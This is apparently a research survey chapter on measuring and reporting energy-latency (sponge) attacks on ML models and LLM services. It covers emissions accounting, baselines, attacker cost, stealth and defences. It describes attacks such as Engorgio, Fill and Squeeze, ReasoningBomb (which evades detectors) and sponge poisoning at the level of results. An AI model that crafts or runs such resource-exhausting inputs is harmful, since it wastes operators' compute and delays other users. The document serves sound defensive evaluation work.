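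Attack papers generally seem to report energy but not emissions. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) inferred from the rise in energy use that sponge examples could make a model's emissions "skyrocket", and noted that Shumailov and colleagues had called for more research on emissions from inference. Hasan and colleagues used CodeCarbon, a package that can also estimate emissions, but plotted only energy and latency. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* gives an energy total for a year, which one more multiplication would convert to emissions.

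### The conversion

For a model running in a data centre, the calculation is

added emissions = added device energy × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity

The usual measure of data-centre overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other services add 20% to the computing equipment's energy use.

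In tests by Ni and colleagues, 1,000 attacked requests to Qwen2.5-VL added 1.25 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy. Assuming a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the added emissions are 1.25 × 1.2 × 400 = 600 grams. Neither the GPU reading nor the PUE accounts for processors, memory, networking and storage, which can add 30% or more to GPU energy, according to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025). If the attack raised their consumption in proportion, adding 30% would bring the total to about 780 grams.

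Manufacturing and disposing of the hardware also causes emissions, known as embodied emissions. The foundation, an industry body whose members include Google and Microsoft, spreads them over the life of the device. In an example from its *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a device has 1,000 kilograms of embodied emissions and a life of four years, so reserving it for one hour accounts for about 28 grams. If that device were a server with four GPUs, each GPU-hour would account for about 7 grams. At that rate, the 6.60 GPU-hours that the attack on Qwen2.5-VL added per 1,000 requests would account for about 47 grams.

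These 47 grams need a separate line because the attack did not cause them. The factory emitted them before the attack began, and the attack only changes which requests they are assigned to. The attack causes new embodied emissions only if it leads the operator to buy more hardware or replace it sooner. The embodied figure is also less certain than the energy figure because manufacturers' data can be hard to obtain, as the Green Software Foundation acknowledges.

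The spiking network that recognises gestures runs on a small device, so no data-centre overhead applies. The fixed pattern added 808 microjoules per inference. At one inference per second, Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that this adds up to 25.5 kilojoules (7.1 watt-hours) a year, or about 2.8 grams of CO2-equivalent at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. This may be slightly high, because each gesture recording lasts 1.45 seconds. A device that processed recordings one after another would add about 2 grams a year. A million such devices would add 2 to 3 tonnes a year.

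### Choosing a carbon intensity

The assumed 400 grams per kilowatt-hour depends on several choices, including whether to use average or marginal intensity. Average intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. Marginal intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour from the generation that meets additional demand. Suppose 80% of a grid's electricity comes from wind and nuclear plants that emit nothing while running, and 20% from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average intensity is 90 grams per kilowatt-hour. But if the wind and nuclear plants are already producing all they can, a gas plant supplies the extra electricity for an attack, and the marginal intensity is 450 grams per kilowatt-hour.

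Both are location-based, meaning they describe the grid that supplies the device. Market-based accounting instead uses the electricity a company has contracted to buy, including certificates for renewable energy. The table applies these methods to the 1.5 kilowatt-hours (1.25 × 1.2) from the Qwen2.5-VL example.

| Accounting method | Grams per kWh | Emissions per 1,000 attacked requests |
|---|---|---|
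| Location-based, average | 90 | 135 g |
| Location-based, marginal, gas plant responds | 450 | 675 g |
| Location-based, marginal, surplus solar power at midday | 0 | 0 g |
| Market-based, contracts cover all consumption | 0 | 0 g |

The two zeros mean different things. At midday, the attack uses solar power that the grid would otherwise have wasted. In the last row, a gas plant may still burn more fuel because of the attack, but the company's contracts assign no emissions to the attack.

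Marginal intensity better estimates the emissions an attack added. For an attack that lasts an afternoon, the short-run figure is appropriate, since it takes the existing power stations as given. Sponge poisoning could raise a model's energy consumption for years, and a lasting rise in demand can influence which power stations get built, so a long-run marginal figure would suit it better. If an attack drains a phone, the emissions depend on where and when the owner recharges it, which may be hours later.

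### What would have happened without the attack

Carbon accounting usually divides total energy among requests, but an attack's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The device in the earlier idle-power example, which draws 30 watts when idle and 150 watts during inference, uses an average of 1,920 joules per normal request. One more 1-second request would add only 120 joules, because the device would draw 30 watts during that second anyway.

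The attack in that example lengthens a request by 9 seconds. On an otherwise idle machine, this adds 1,080 joules, or 0.12 grams of emissions at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the machine is already working at full power, the attack adds almost no energy but takes 9 seconds away from other requests. If the server drops those requests, emissions hardly change, but their users lose the service. If it runs them later, the energy use and emissions come later too. If the longer queue causes the operator's software to start a second machine, which stays on for ten minutes, the attack adds about 19,000 joules and 2.1 grams, nearly 18 times as much as on the idle machine.

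An attack can also raise emissions by delaying other work until the marginal emissions intensity of electricity is higher. Suppose an attack at midday, when the marginal intensity is zero, delays a 1 kilowatt-hour batch job until the evening, when the intensity is 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The job uses the same energy but now causes 450 grams of emissions.

The attacker's computation also adds emissions. Raptis and Stratigopoulos took about a minute on an A100 GPU to construct their fixed pattern. At an assumed 400 watts, that is 24 kilojoules, nearly as much as the pattern adds on one device in a year. The attacker constructs the pattern only once, so if thousands of devices receive it, constructing it accounts for a negligible share of the total.

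### Scaling up a served model

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimates that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy and produces 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent. The energy figure already includes idle machines and data-centre overhead, so multiplying it by a PUE would count the overhead twice.

If an attack made a million such prompts use ten times as much energy, it would add 2.16 watt-hours per prompt, or 2,160 kilowatt-hours in total. At 400 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, that is 864 kilograms, somewhat more than the BERT training figure. Multiplying Google's own emissions figure by ten instead gives an increase of only 270 kilograms, largely because Google used market-based accounting.

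The tenfold increase is an assumption. Ni and colleagues lengthened the output of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by a median factor of 1.07, which suggests a much smaller effect. If energy rose by the same factor from Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt, a million attacked requests would add about 17 kilowatt-hours, or 7 kilograms of emissions. This estimate is rough, partly because Ni and colleagues attacked prompts with pictures rather than text alone. The total for a million prompts also depends on the mean energy per prompt, not the median, and a few very long responses could raise the mean considerably.

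Brachemi Meftah and colleagues argue that increases that seem negligible in the short term can accumulate into "substantial economic and environmental repercussions". That depends on the size of each increase as well as the number of requests. In their tests, uniform inputs added 1.09 millijoules per image to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A billion such images would add 0.3 kilowatt-hours, or about 120 grams of emissions. The argument is more plausible for text generators, where a tenfold increase from 0.24 watt-hours adds 0.86 grams per request. Four of those requests would emit more than the attack on the spiking gesture network does in a year.

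### What the carbon standards can supply

ISO/IEC (2024) adopted the foundation's Software Carbon Intensity specification as international standard 21031 in March 2024. It defines a score as

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

where E is energy in kilowatt-hours, I is carbon intensity, M is embodied emissions and R is a functional unit, such as a request or a user. E includes the data centre's overhead and all the energy used by reserved hardware, even when that hardware is idle.

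The specification also requires anyone measuring the effect of a change to calculate the score the same way before and after it. For an attack, this means using the same boundary, functional unit and carbon intensity in both runs.

The foundation's current text excludes market-based measures of carbon intensity but allows average, short-run marginal or long-run marginal intensity. Two correct scores for the same attack on the grid with 20% gas could therefore differ by a factor of five. The ISO/IEC edition's table of contents includes the heading "Location-based marginal carbon intensity", so that edition may be stricter.

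The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a later version for AI, with one score for providers, covering development, training and deployment efficiency, and another for consumers, covering inference and monitoring. Sponge poisoning happens during training, but the extra energy would appear in the consumer score. *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* gives a timeline with publication in the first quarter of 2026 and submission to ISO in the second. A foundation article about a training programme puts the submission "later this year", so the submission appears to have slipped. ETSI, a European standards body, has a separate document in final draft, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026).

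The functional unit can determine whether an SCI for AI score reveals an attack. The specification allows tokens as the unit for language models, but a score per token, like latency per token, can improve as outputs get longer. If an attack lengthens a response from 50 tokens and 200 joules to 500 tokens and 1,550 joules, energy per request rises by a factor of 7.75, but energy per token falls from 4 joules to 3.1. The worked example in *Introducing GSF Reference Implementations* avoids this problem by using one user request as the unit, even though each request involves three calls to a language model. The same unit would also reveal an attack that made an agent call its model more often. However, no rate reveals an attack that only sends more requests of the usual kind, because total emissions rise while emissions per request stay the same.

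The standards also do not provide the energy measurement. Where no measured value is available, the Green Software Foundation's worked example uses a calibrated estimate. An estimate that assumed a fixed amount of energy per token would capture the effect of an attack that lengthens outputs but miss one that raises activation density. The law may not give outsiders access to energy data either. The foundation reads the EU AI Act as requiring providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption but not emissions, and as restricting disclosure to the authorities.

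### Ranking attacks by emissions

If every attack in a comparison has the same overhead and carbon intensity, converting energy to emissions multiplies every result by the same number and cannot change the ranking. Energy Score, for example, which was developed by Hugging Face and others, expresses each model's result in CO2-equivalent per 1,000 requests. According to the foundation's 2025 report, it evens out regional differences in carbon intensity so that models can be compared. Its ranking should therefore be the same as a ranking by energy.

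When the intensities differ, the ranking can change for reasons unrelated to the attacks. An attack that adds 2 watt-hours on a grid with 50 grams per kilowatt-hour emits 0.1 grams, while one that adds 1 watt-hour on a grid with 500 emits 0.5. If the researchers swapped laboratories, the first attack would emit 1 gram and the second 0.05. Emissions add no information about which attack is stronger, but they help an operator estimate the damage from an attack on a particular service, or decide where and when to run work that the attack has delayed.

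Readers can calculate emissions with whichever carbon intensity suits their purpose if a paper reports the added energy, what the meter covered, and where and when the test ran. If the paper gives only grams of emissions, they cannot recover the energy without knowing the carbon intensity and overhead the researchers used.

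## Baselines, ceilings and the attacker's own cost

Damage figures, whether in seconds, joules or grams of CO2, compare an attack with a reference point, and the choice of reference point can determine the result. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that Fill and Squeeze multiplied users' time to first token by 75 to 742 relative to benign baselines. Their introduction gives 20 to 280 times "compared to the existing attacks". Gu and colleagues list the lower range in a table where the notes define every factor relative to a benign reference, so a reader of that table would think the attack delays users about a third as much as the abstract reports.

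### Choosing the benign inputs

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

amplification factor = metric under attack ÷ median of the same metric over matched benign inputs

The benign inputs must run on the same model and hardware, with the same generation settings, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They should also come from the same type of task and have similar normal answer lengths. If the attack altered an existing photograph or sentence, the baseline is the unaltered original instead of the median of the benign inputs.

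Using the median as the baseline keeps a few very long normal answers from inflating the denominator, but an operator's total cost depends on the mean. If five normal requests take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 seconds, the median is 3 seconds and the mean is 10. An attacked request that takes 30 seconds is then 10 times the median but only 3 times the mean.

Researchers have to choose the benign inputs without using anything the attack changed. Suppose an attack lengthens answers from 20 tokens to 400, and a researcher compares them with benign prompts that also produce 400 tokens. The factor comes out close to 1, even though the attack made the answers 20 times longer. Matching on the length of the answer before the attack avoids this. Leaving out inputs that the attack failed to slow down overstates the factor, because the average then covers only the successes.

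An attack's measured effect also depends on whether the baseline is the average normal input or the one that uses the most energy. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, uniform inputs used 2.2% more energy than the average ordinary image but only 0.2% more than the highest-energy one. Average energy use for each of the other five attacks fell within the range of ordinary images. An operator needs the first figure to estimate a year's electricity use, and an engineer needs the second to check whether a device can handle its hardest input.

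The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero, as it can be for a detector run on footage of an empty road. A median baseline is zero whenever more than half the frames are empty, even if many others contain objects. Adding a small constant to both values doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the constant. If an attack raises the number of boxes from 0 to 60, adding 1 to both gives a factor of 61 and adding 0.1 gives a factor of 601. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change and the value under attack instead. When the baseline is just above zero, they ask authors to print it beside the ratio.

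### Ten pairs, several headlines

The table shows invented response times for ten inputs before and after an attack altered them.

| Input | Normal (s) | Attacked (s) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 0.8 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| E | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| G | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| H | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| I | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| J | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 40 | 112 | – |

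An author could truthfully write that the attack slows the model "by up to 50 times", because 50 is the largest of the ten slowdown factors. Their mean is 10 and their median is 3.5. Dividing the mean attacked time (11.2 seconds) by the mean normal time (4 seconds) gives 2.8.

The ratio of means, 2.8, is the useful figure for an operator whose traffic resembles these ten inputs, because the server has 2.8 times as much work to do. The mean of the factors weights every input equally, however little time it normally takes, so input A contributes half of the total. Removing A lowers the mean factor from 10 to 5.6, but lowers the ratio of means only from 2.8 to 2.6. The maximum tends to rise as researchers test more inputs, so a large study can report a higher maximum than a small one for the same attack.

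If the attacker had written these inputs from scratch, there would be no originals to pair them with, so the denominator would be the median normal time, 3 seconds. The largest factor would then be 16 ÷ 3, or 5.3. Gu and colleagues warn against presenting such results as a distribution of paired ratios, because no attacked input corresponds to a particular normal one.

When an attack alters each input separately, the statistical unit is the matched pair of normal and attacked times for one input. The ten slowdown factors have a mean of 10 with a standard error of about 4.8, so the mean is very uncertain. Timing the same ten inputs again would hardly change that. Anyone who estimates the uncertainty by resampling should draw whole pairs.

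In a test of a shared server, each complete run of the workload is one observation. Requests in one queue delay each other, so 10,000 slow responses may all result from a single backlog. Gu and colleagues therefore count by run or by random seed.

### Dividing by normal cost, headroom or a budget

Dividing an input's energy use or latency by the normal value shows how many times higher it is than usual. This ratio is useful for estimating lost capacity, but it favours attacks on inputs that normally take almost no energy or time.

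A second approach compares the added cost with the distance to the ceiling:

share of headroom used = (cost under attack − normal cost) ÷ (ceiling − normal cost)

The recovered share for token-dropping transformers has this form, with the full model's operations as the ceiling. It measures how close an attack came to its maximum possible effect. Suppose an output limit caps every request in the table at 20 seconds. The attack could then have added at most 160 seconds across the ten inputs, and it added 72, or 45% of the headroom.

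If the operator lowers the ceiling to 16 seconds, none of the attacked times change, but the share rises to 72 ÷ 120, or 60%, so a protective measure makes the attack look more successful. The share is also misleading if the ceiling is only the best result anyone has found. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* calls its per-input attack the "achievable ceiling", but a better search might exceed it. Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a maximum that someone has proved or established by exhaustive testing.

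At a ceiling, an attack can also cause data loss instead of delay. Gu and colleagues cite AESOP, an attack on chains of models in which one model's predictions determine how much work the next ones receive. With batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds in place, the operator had to either let throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second or discard 96.7% of the data. If the operator discards the data, the remaining inputs may finish on time, and comparing their latencies would miss most of the damage.

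The third denominator is a budget, such as a deadline or an energy allowance, which relates the attack to what the system can tolerate. The next table applies all three denominators to inputs A, G and I.

| Input | Factor | Share of headroom used (20-second ceiling) | Result with an 11-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.2 → 10 s | 50 | 49% | 1 s early |
| G, 5 → 15 s | 3 | 67% | 4 s late |
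| I, 8 → 12 s | 1.5 | 33% | 1 s late |

Each column ranks the three inputs differently. Input A has by far the largest factor but meets the deadline, while input I misses it after a rise of only 50%. Gu and colleagues likewise call a fivefold slowdown harmless if it still meets the deadline and a 1.5-fold slowdown catastrophic if it doesn't.

Results based on a budget depend heavily on where the designer sets it. The share of late responses among all ten inputs rises from 10% to 70% with a 9.5-second deadline, from 10% to 50% with the 11-second deadline, and from 0% to 30% with a 12.5-second deadline. A budget-based result therefore applies to one system and is a poor way to rank attacks across systems with different budgets.

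Energy allowances and deadlines also need different treatment, because energy adds up over many inputs, while a deadline applies to each result separately. Suppose a sensor may use 1,000 joules a day and normally uses 600. One input that uses 50 joules instead of 1 hardly matters, but an attack that adds 450 joules over the day exhausts the allowance, even if no single input is unusual. With a deadline, one slow input can be enough to cause harm.

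### What the attacker spends

An amplification factor leaves out the effort behind it. Gu and colleagues separate the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and include failed attempts because the attacker pays for those too. These costs can be combined as

cost per success = (preparation cost + attempts × cost per attempt) ÷ successful attempts

Suppose preparation costs $100, each attempt costs 2 cents and a quarter of attempts succeed. The average cost per success is $4.08 after 100 attempts and 12 cents after 10,000. A paper that reports only the 2 cents per attempt leaves out most of the cost per success in both cases.

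Attacks vary widely in how much work the attacker does in advance and how much for each input. Gu and colleagues report that one Engorgio prompt for LLaMA-7B takes about 165 seconds to create on an H100 GPU and can then be reused. The per-input attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* takes about 4 minutes on an A100 for every gesture recording, so an attacker can't use it on a live stream. The reusable fixed pattern takes only about a minute in total to prepare.

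Wang and colleagues calculate the attacker's cost for three ways of preparing a prompt. If the attacker optimises prompts on their own copy of a model, the cost is GPU time × average power × electricity price. If they search by querying a service, it is the total fee for the input and output tokens of every query. If they use a prompt in ordinary language, which needs no search, it is the fee for a single query and response. By this accounting, the ordinary-language prompts cost 100 to 500 times less than optimised ones.

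The two formulas are not fully comparable because they count different costs. The formula for optimised prompts counts the electricity used in the search but omits hardware and the fee for sending the finished prompt. The formula for ordinary-language prompts counts only that fee. At an assumed 700 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Engorgio's 165 seconds use about half a cent of electricity. Renting the GPU for that time at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about 14 cents, nearly 30 times as much.

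Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that searching for attack inputs by querying a service can take prohibitively long, partly because the target slows down as the inputs improve. They also criticise the assumption that an attacker can send unlimited queries, since most providers charge for them. *ThinkTrap* (2025), which describes an attack on language-model services, accounts for this by limiting the number of tokens the attacker can use in the search.

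An attacker who spends more does not necessarily cause more damage. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the full Fill and Squeeze attack cost $0.74 and raised the average time to first token to 12.1 seconds. A version without one of the attack's two main phases cost $1.19 and left that average at a normal 0.095 seconds.

An attack can also cost less in total but cause less waiting per dollar. When Wang and colleagues tested Gemma3-12B on SGLang, another serving system, LoopLLM cost $0.99 and caused an average wait of 267 seconds, while Fill and Squeeze cost $0.86 and caused an average wait of 212 seconds. The researchers present the lower cost as an advantage of Fill and Squeeze, but it caused about 247 seconds of average waiting per dollar, compared with about 270 for LoopLLM.

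The access an attack requires is harder to quantify. An attacker may need a model's weights, control of its training data, or a spot beside a road to set up a projector. In one test described by Gu and colleagues, changing 31 bits of a detector's parameters slowed it by a factor of 20.4, but such attacks require physical access to the machine or a program running on it. A prompt that caused the same slowdown through a public website would be a much more practical threat.

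Attacks often weaken when the attacker has less access, so evaluations should report the level of access alongside any factor of increase. Engorgio made outputs about 2 to 13 times as long when the attacker knew the model's weights. When prompts were made on a base model and sent to its fine-tuned versions, outputs were only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. A version of GateDrain that sees only whether an image went to the cloud needs up to 31 such observations per image, which a provider might notice or limit.

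### Comparing the attacker's cost with the victim's

Gu and colleagues consider the ratio of the victim's cost to the attacker's cost meaningful only when both are in the same unit, such as money. They cite DeepSloth as one of the few papers that relate the damage from an attack to the attacker's computing time. As with energy, the victim's cost should include only what the attack added.

*ReasoningBomb* borrows its amplification ratio, which compares output with input, from network attacks in which a small request makes a server send a large reply to the victim. That ratio has a clear meaning for network traffic because both directions are measured in bytes, but prompt tokens and output tokens require different amounts of computation and usually have different prices. If the service charges for reasoning tokens, the attacker pays for the long output as well as the short prompt, and most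 of the attacker's apparent advantage disappears.

Even joules can be a poor unit for comparing the attacker with the victim. A GPU drawing an assumed 400 watts uses 96 kilojoules in the 4 minutes it takes to alter one gesture recording. The recording adds an estimated 13.24 millijoules to one inference on the victim's chip, so the attacker uses about 7 million times as much energy as the victim loses. But the attacker's energy comes from a wall socket and costs less than half a cent, while the victim's comes from a battery that someone may have to travel to replace. A comparison in money reflects this difference but requires estimating what the battery's energy is worth to its owner.

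On a paid service, the attacker's fees are the provider's income. Suppose a provider charges $1.50 per million output tokens and spends $0.50 generating them. An attack that produces 10 million tokens earns the provider a $10 profit if the server has spare capacity. The attack does harm if it delays or displaces other customers, but comparing the attacker's fees with the provider's GPU costs would not measure that harm.

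*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) considers free public websites that offer models handling both images and text. The attacker pays nothing directly to use these sites, and the provider bears the full GPU cost. The ratio of provider cost to attacker cost has a zero denominator in this case, so the provider's added cost per request is the more useful figure.

Low cost makes an attack available to more people and easier to repeat, which matters a great deal for a public chatbot. Cost is a weaker guide to an attack's seriousness when a single delay can injure someone. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker might spend a large sum to delay one action by one vehicle. An attack that costs $10,000 and adds two seconds of computing time wastes very little electricity for the money, but those two seconds could cause a collision. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the attacker's effort beside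 the damage, but not using that effort to measure how serious the attack is.

### Stealth and preserved accuracy

Two attacks with the same cost and factor may still differ in how easy they are to notice. According to Gu and colleagues, DeepSloth lowered accuracy by 75 to 99% when the attacker knew the model, while DeSparsify preserved the original predictions.

Preserving accuracy restricts the changes an attacker can make, so it often lowers the factor. But a weaker attack can still be more noticeable. The fixed pattern for spiking networks added less work than the per-input attack but preserved only 73 to 91% of predictions, compared with at least 98%.

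A fair comparison holds both attacks to the same limits, set in advance. Researchers might allow each attack to lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, then compare the energy added. If no single accuracy limit suits every use, they can report the added energy at several levels of accuracy loss. Suppose one attack adds 20% to energy use with a 1-point loss, and another adds 40% with a 30-point loss. The second is more dangerous if the owner never checks the model's answers, but an owner who would replace a visibly faulty model has more to fear from the first, because its errors are harder to notice.

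Stealth also depends on who is checking and what they can observe. Sponge poisoning does not alter inputs, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues consider it less stealthy than a backdoor because it raises energy use on all inputs, which an owner could discover by measuring the model before deployment. *ReasoningBomb* reports that its prompts evaded 99.8% of checks on the input, 98.7% on the output and 98.4% on both together. Those rates apply to the detectors it tested, and a simple limit on reasoning tokens would restrict the extra computation without needing to detect the attack.

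Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to take a service down immediately may not care whether the inputs look normal. Requiring such an attack to preserve accuracy would understate the damage it can do. The requirement is still needed for an attacker who hopes to raise a company's electricity bill unnoticed for a year, because dropping it would overstate that threat.

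## A common reporting record tried on published attacks

An evaluation has to report the baseline, the ceiling and the resources the attacker needs alongside any damage figure, because all three affect what the figure means. Gu and colleagues propose five dimensions for reporting them. A record based on these dimensions, filled in for four published attacks, has no unit of time or energy common to all four, and which attack looks worst depends on the measure.

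### The five dimensions

Gu and colleagues follow the example of research on integrity attacks, whose benchmarks specify what the attacker knows, how much an input may change and what counts as success. Papers on energy-latency attacks often leave the attacker's access and the target metric unspecified, or define them inconsistently.

| Dimension | What to report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker can alter (input, prompt, weights or hardware), what they know about the model, and how many queries or how large a change they may use |
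| Cost metric | At least one work count beside any time or frame rate |
| Baseline | The cost of normal inputs, and whether this is the average or the highest |
| Downstream impact | The effect on the whole system, such as missed deadlines, collisions or lost capacity |
| Defence interaction | Whether the researchers tested the attack against the limits or monitors of a deployed system |

For downstream impact, Gu and colleagues also want the details that connect a slow component to a failing system: the normal response time, the component's share of it, the deadline, the ceiling, and what the system does with a late result. Most papers give the factor for one component and some give an outcome such as a crash rate, but few give the details in between.

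A defence can greatly change a result. TrackShield, a defence that Gu also worked on, limits how many tracks and detections a tracker tries to match. On a Jetson AGX Orin with a 50-millisecond deadline, SlowTrack made the pipeline miss every deadline. With TrackShield, the pipeline missed 0.7% of them, and tracking time fell from 139.9 to 6.27 milliseconds. TrackShield did little for a tracker that also compares the appearance of objects, because that comparison happens before the limit applies and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

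Defences also have drawbacks for normal users. In a test where the attacker used many false identities, the strictest defence against GateDrain lowered ordinary users' p99 latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It also made the cloud reject 52.1% of legitimate requests from users without accounts, up from 2.8%. A record that gave only the latency would make this defence appear to have almost no drawbacks.

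### What earlier comparisons covered

*SoK* (Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review presented at the USENIX Security Symposium, groups attacks by what varies from input to input: the computation within one inference, the number of inference steps, or the number of outputs that later stages must process. It defines an attack as a search for the change to an input x that maximises a cost C(N, H, x), where N is the network and H the hardware, so the cost of an attack depends on the machine as well as the input.

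Rathnasuriya and colleagues also tested two simple defences against attacks of different kinds. One compresses each image as a JPEG, and the other smooths it by blending neighbouring pixels. The following results are for NICGSlowDown, which lengthens image captions, and for DeepSloth on a ResNet-56 network with early exits.

| Measure | Normal | Attacked | Attacked, JPEG | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
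| Caption length, tokens | 10.7 | 62 | 11 | Slightly shorter |
| Caption quality, BLEU | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0.077 | Almost no recovery |
| ResNet-56 early-exit efficacy | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-56 accuracy | 77.99% | 19.85% | 52.19% | 57.13% |

JPEG compression brought caption length back to normal but recovered only about half of the BLEU score. On ResNet-56, it recovered 56% of the lost accuracy but only 13% of the lost efficacy (roughly the average share of computation saved). Measuring computation alone would make the defence look excellent for captions and nearly useless for early exits, while measuring output quality would make the two results look similar.

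The choice of efficiency measure also matters. Gu and colleagues report that DefQ, a form of JPEG compression designed to counter DeepSloth, restored the share of images that exit early to more than 85% on networks including a ResNet-56. This share can't be compared directly with an efficacy of 0.08, because an image that leaves at the second-last exit counts as an early exit but saves very little computation.

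These defences may also be weaker than the results suggest, because an attacker can prepare for them. Gu and colleagues report that attacks optimised to survive preprocessing defeated all 12 preprocessing defences tested against GateDrain, again sending at least 99.8% of images to the cloud. The defence field therefore needs to record whether the attacker knew about the defence.

The *SoK* presentation also describes an attack on video as increasing inference time by 251% and lowering the frame rate from 40 to 16 frames per second. At the lower rate, each frame takes 2.5 times as long, an increase of 150%, so the 251% is probably the attacked time as a percentage of the normal time. Giving both times in milliseconds would have prevented the confusion.

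Other comparisons of attacks are narrower. EVADE tested four attacks on NMS, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested six attacks on zero-skipping. Gu and colleagues call for a benchmark that tests perception and language-model serving together, because a self-driving car may use both.

### A record for four attacks

The next table applies a common record to uniform inputs, DeepSloth, NMTSloth and Groundswell, which together cover all three groups in *SoK*. Where possible, it gives values before and after the attack, because readers can't recover them from a factor alone. The ceiling and hardware have their own rows because the other figures are hard to interpret without them. The researchers may have measured values marked "Not found".

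| Field | Uniform inputs | DeepSloth | NMTSloth | Groundswell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | Helsinki-NLP translator, one replaced token | YOLOv5s, strongest setting |
| Work count | Post-ReLU density 0.588 → 0.643 | About 11% → 94% of full computation | Decoder steps × 28.0; step counts not found | Candidates 101 → 19,000 |
| Latency | Not found | 0.5 → 11 ms | CPU × 32.5, GPU × 20.5; average times not found | 15.2 → 41.4 ms |
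| Energy | 50.57 → 51.66 mJ, estimated | Not found | CPU × 31.5, GPU × 16.3; joules not found | Not found |
| Ceiling | 58.40 mJ | Full network; one round trip per image | 512 output tokens | 25,200 candidates |
| Hardware | Simulated accelerator that skips zeros | Small device and Amazon server, 11 ms apart | Intel Xeon CPU; NVIDIA 1080 Ti GPU | RTX 3090 GPU |
| Settings | Batch size not found | Exit thresholds cost up to 5% accuracy; batch size not found | Output limit 512; batch size not found | Confidence threshold and NMS software not found |
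| System effect | Not found | Images sent to server: 5% → 96% | Phone battery used in 300 runs: 1% → 30% | Exceeds a 30 ms budget; effect on driving not found |
| Attacker's access and cost | No access to the model; no optimisation | Full access; about 2 ms of GPU time per image | Full access; search time not found | One pattern for all images; preparation time not found |
| Defences tested | Not found | Adversarial training, JPEG, smoothing, DefQ | Not found | Not found |

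The work count is the only measure of damage available for all four attacks, and its unit differs by column. Latency is missing for uniform inputs, and energy is missing for DeepSloth and Groundswell. NMTSloth has both, but only as ratios.

Some columns combine results from separate experiments. The density and energy figures for uniform inputs come from the 2025 tests by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, because Müller and Quiring measured density but not energy. For DeepSloth, the share of computation comes from one test and the latency from another. A proper record would take every value in a column from the same run, so readers could divide the added time by the added work.

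The battery result for NMTSloth comes from Rathnasuriya and colleagues and appears to be the source of the "30 times" in other papers. That factor is very uncertain because the reported battery drop for normal translations was only 1%. If the phone displayed whole percentages, the real drop could have been between just above zero and almost 2%, so the factor could be as low as about 15 or much higher than 30. Running normal translations until they used 20% of the battery would give a more reliable denominator.

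The attacker's effort also needs to be reported in absolute terms. Gu and colleagues report that Groundswell cut optimisation time by 80%, but that could mean from ten hours to two or from ten minutes to two.

Emissions have no row because a reader can calculate them from the energy. They would be negligible for uniform inputs, and they can't be calculated for the other three attacks because the energy in joules is missing.

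### The order depends on the measure

The next table compares the attacks using four measures calculated from the published values. Headroom is the distance between the normal value and the ceiling.

| Measure | Uniform inputs | DeepSloth | NMTSloth | Groundswell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-count factor | 1.09 | 8.5 | 28 | 188 |
| Latency factor | Not found | 22 | 32.5 (CPU), 20.5 (GPU) | 2.7 |
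| Added latency | Not found | 10.5 ms | 19.5 s, in one example | 26.2 ms |
| Share of headroom used | 14% | 93% | At most about 69% | 75% |

Groundswell has the largest work-count factor and the smallest known latency factor. DeepSloth's latency factor is eight times Groundswell's, but it adds only 10.5 milliseconds, compared with Groundswell's 26.2. DeepSloth comes closest to its ceiling. NMTSloth has a larger latency factor than DeepSloth on a CPU and a slightly smaller one on a GPU.

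The headroom shares are in different units: energy for uniform inputs, computation for DeepSloth, decoder steps for NMTSloth and candidate boxes for Groundswell. NMTSloth's share is an estimate that assumes normal outputs are at most 13 tokens long.

DeepSloth's added 10.5 milliseconds are mostly network delay, so they depend on the distance to the server. If the server were 50 milliseconds away instead of 11, the same attack on the same deep network would add about 46 milliseconds on average by sending 96% of images instead of 5%, which is more than Groundswell adds. The added milliseconds therefore don't show that Groundswell is a stronger attack than DeepSloth.

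Groundswell's result depends on its hardware in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that Overload added 38 milliseconds per image on an A100 and 207 on a Jetson NX, a 5.4-fold difference. Groundswell's added latency is 2.5 times DeepSloth's, so a change of device could easily reverse their order.

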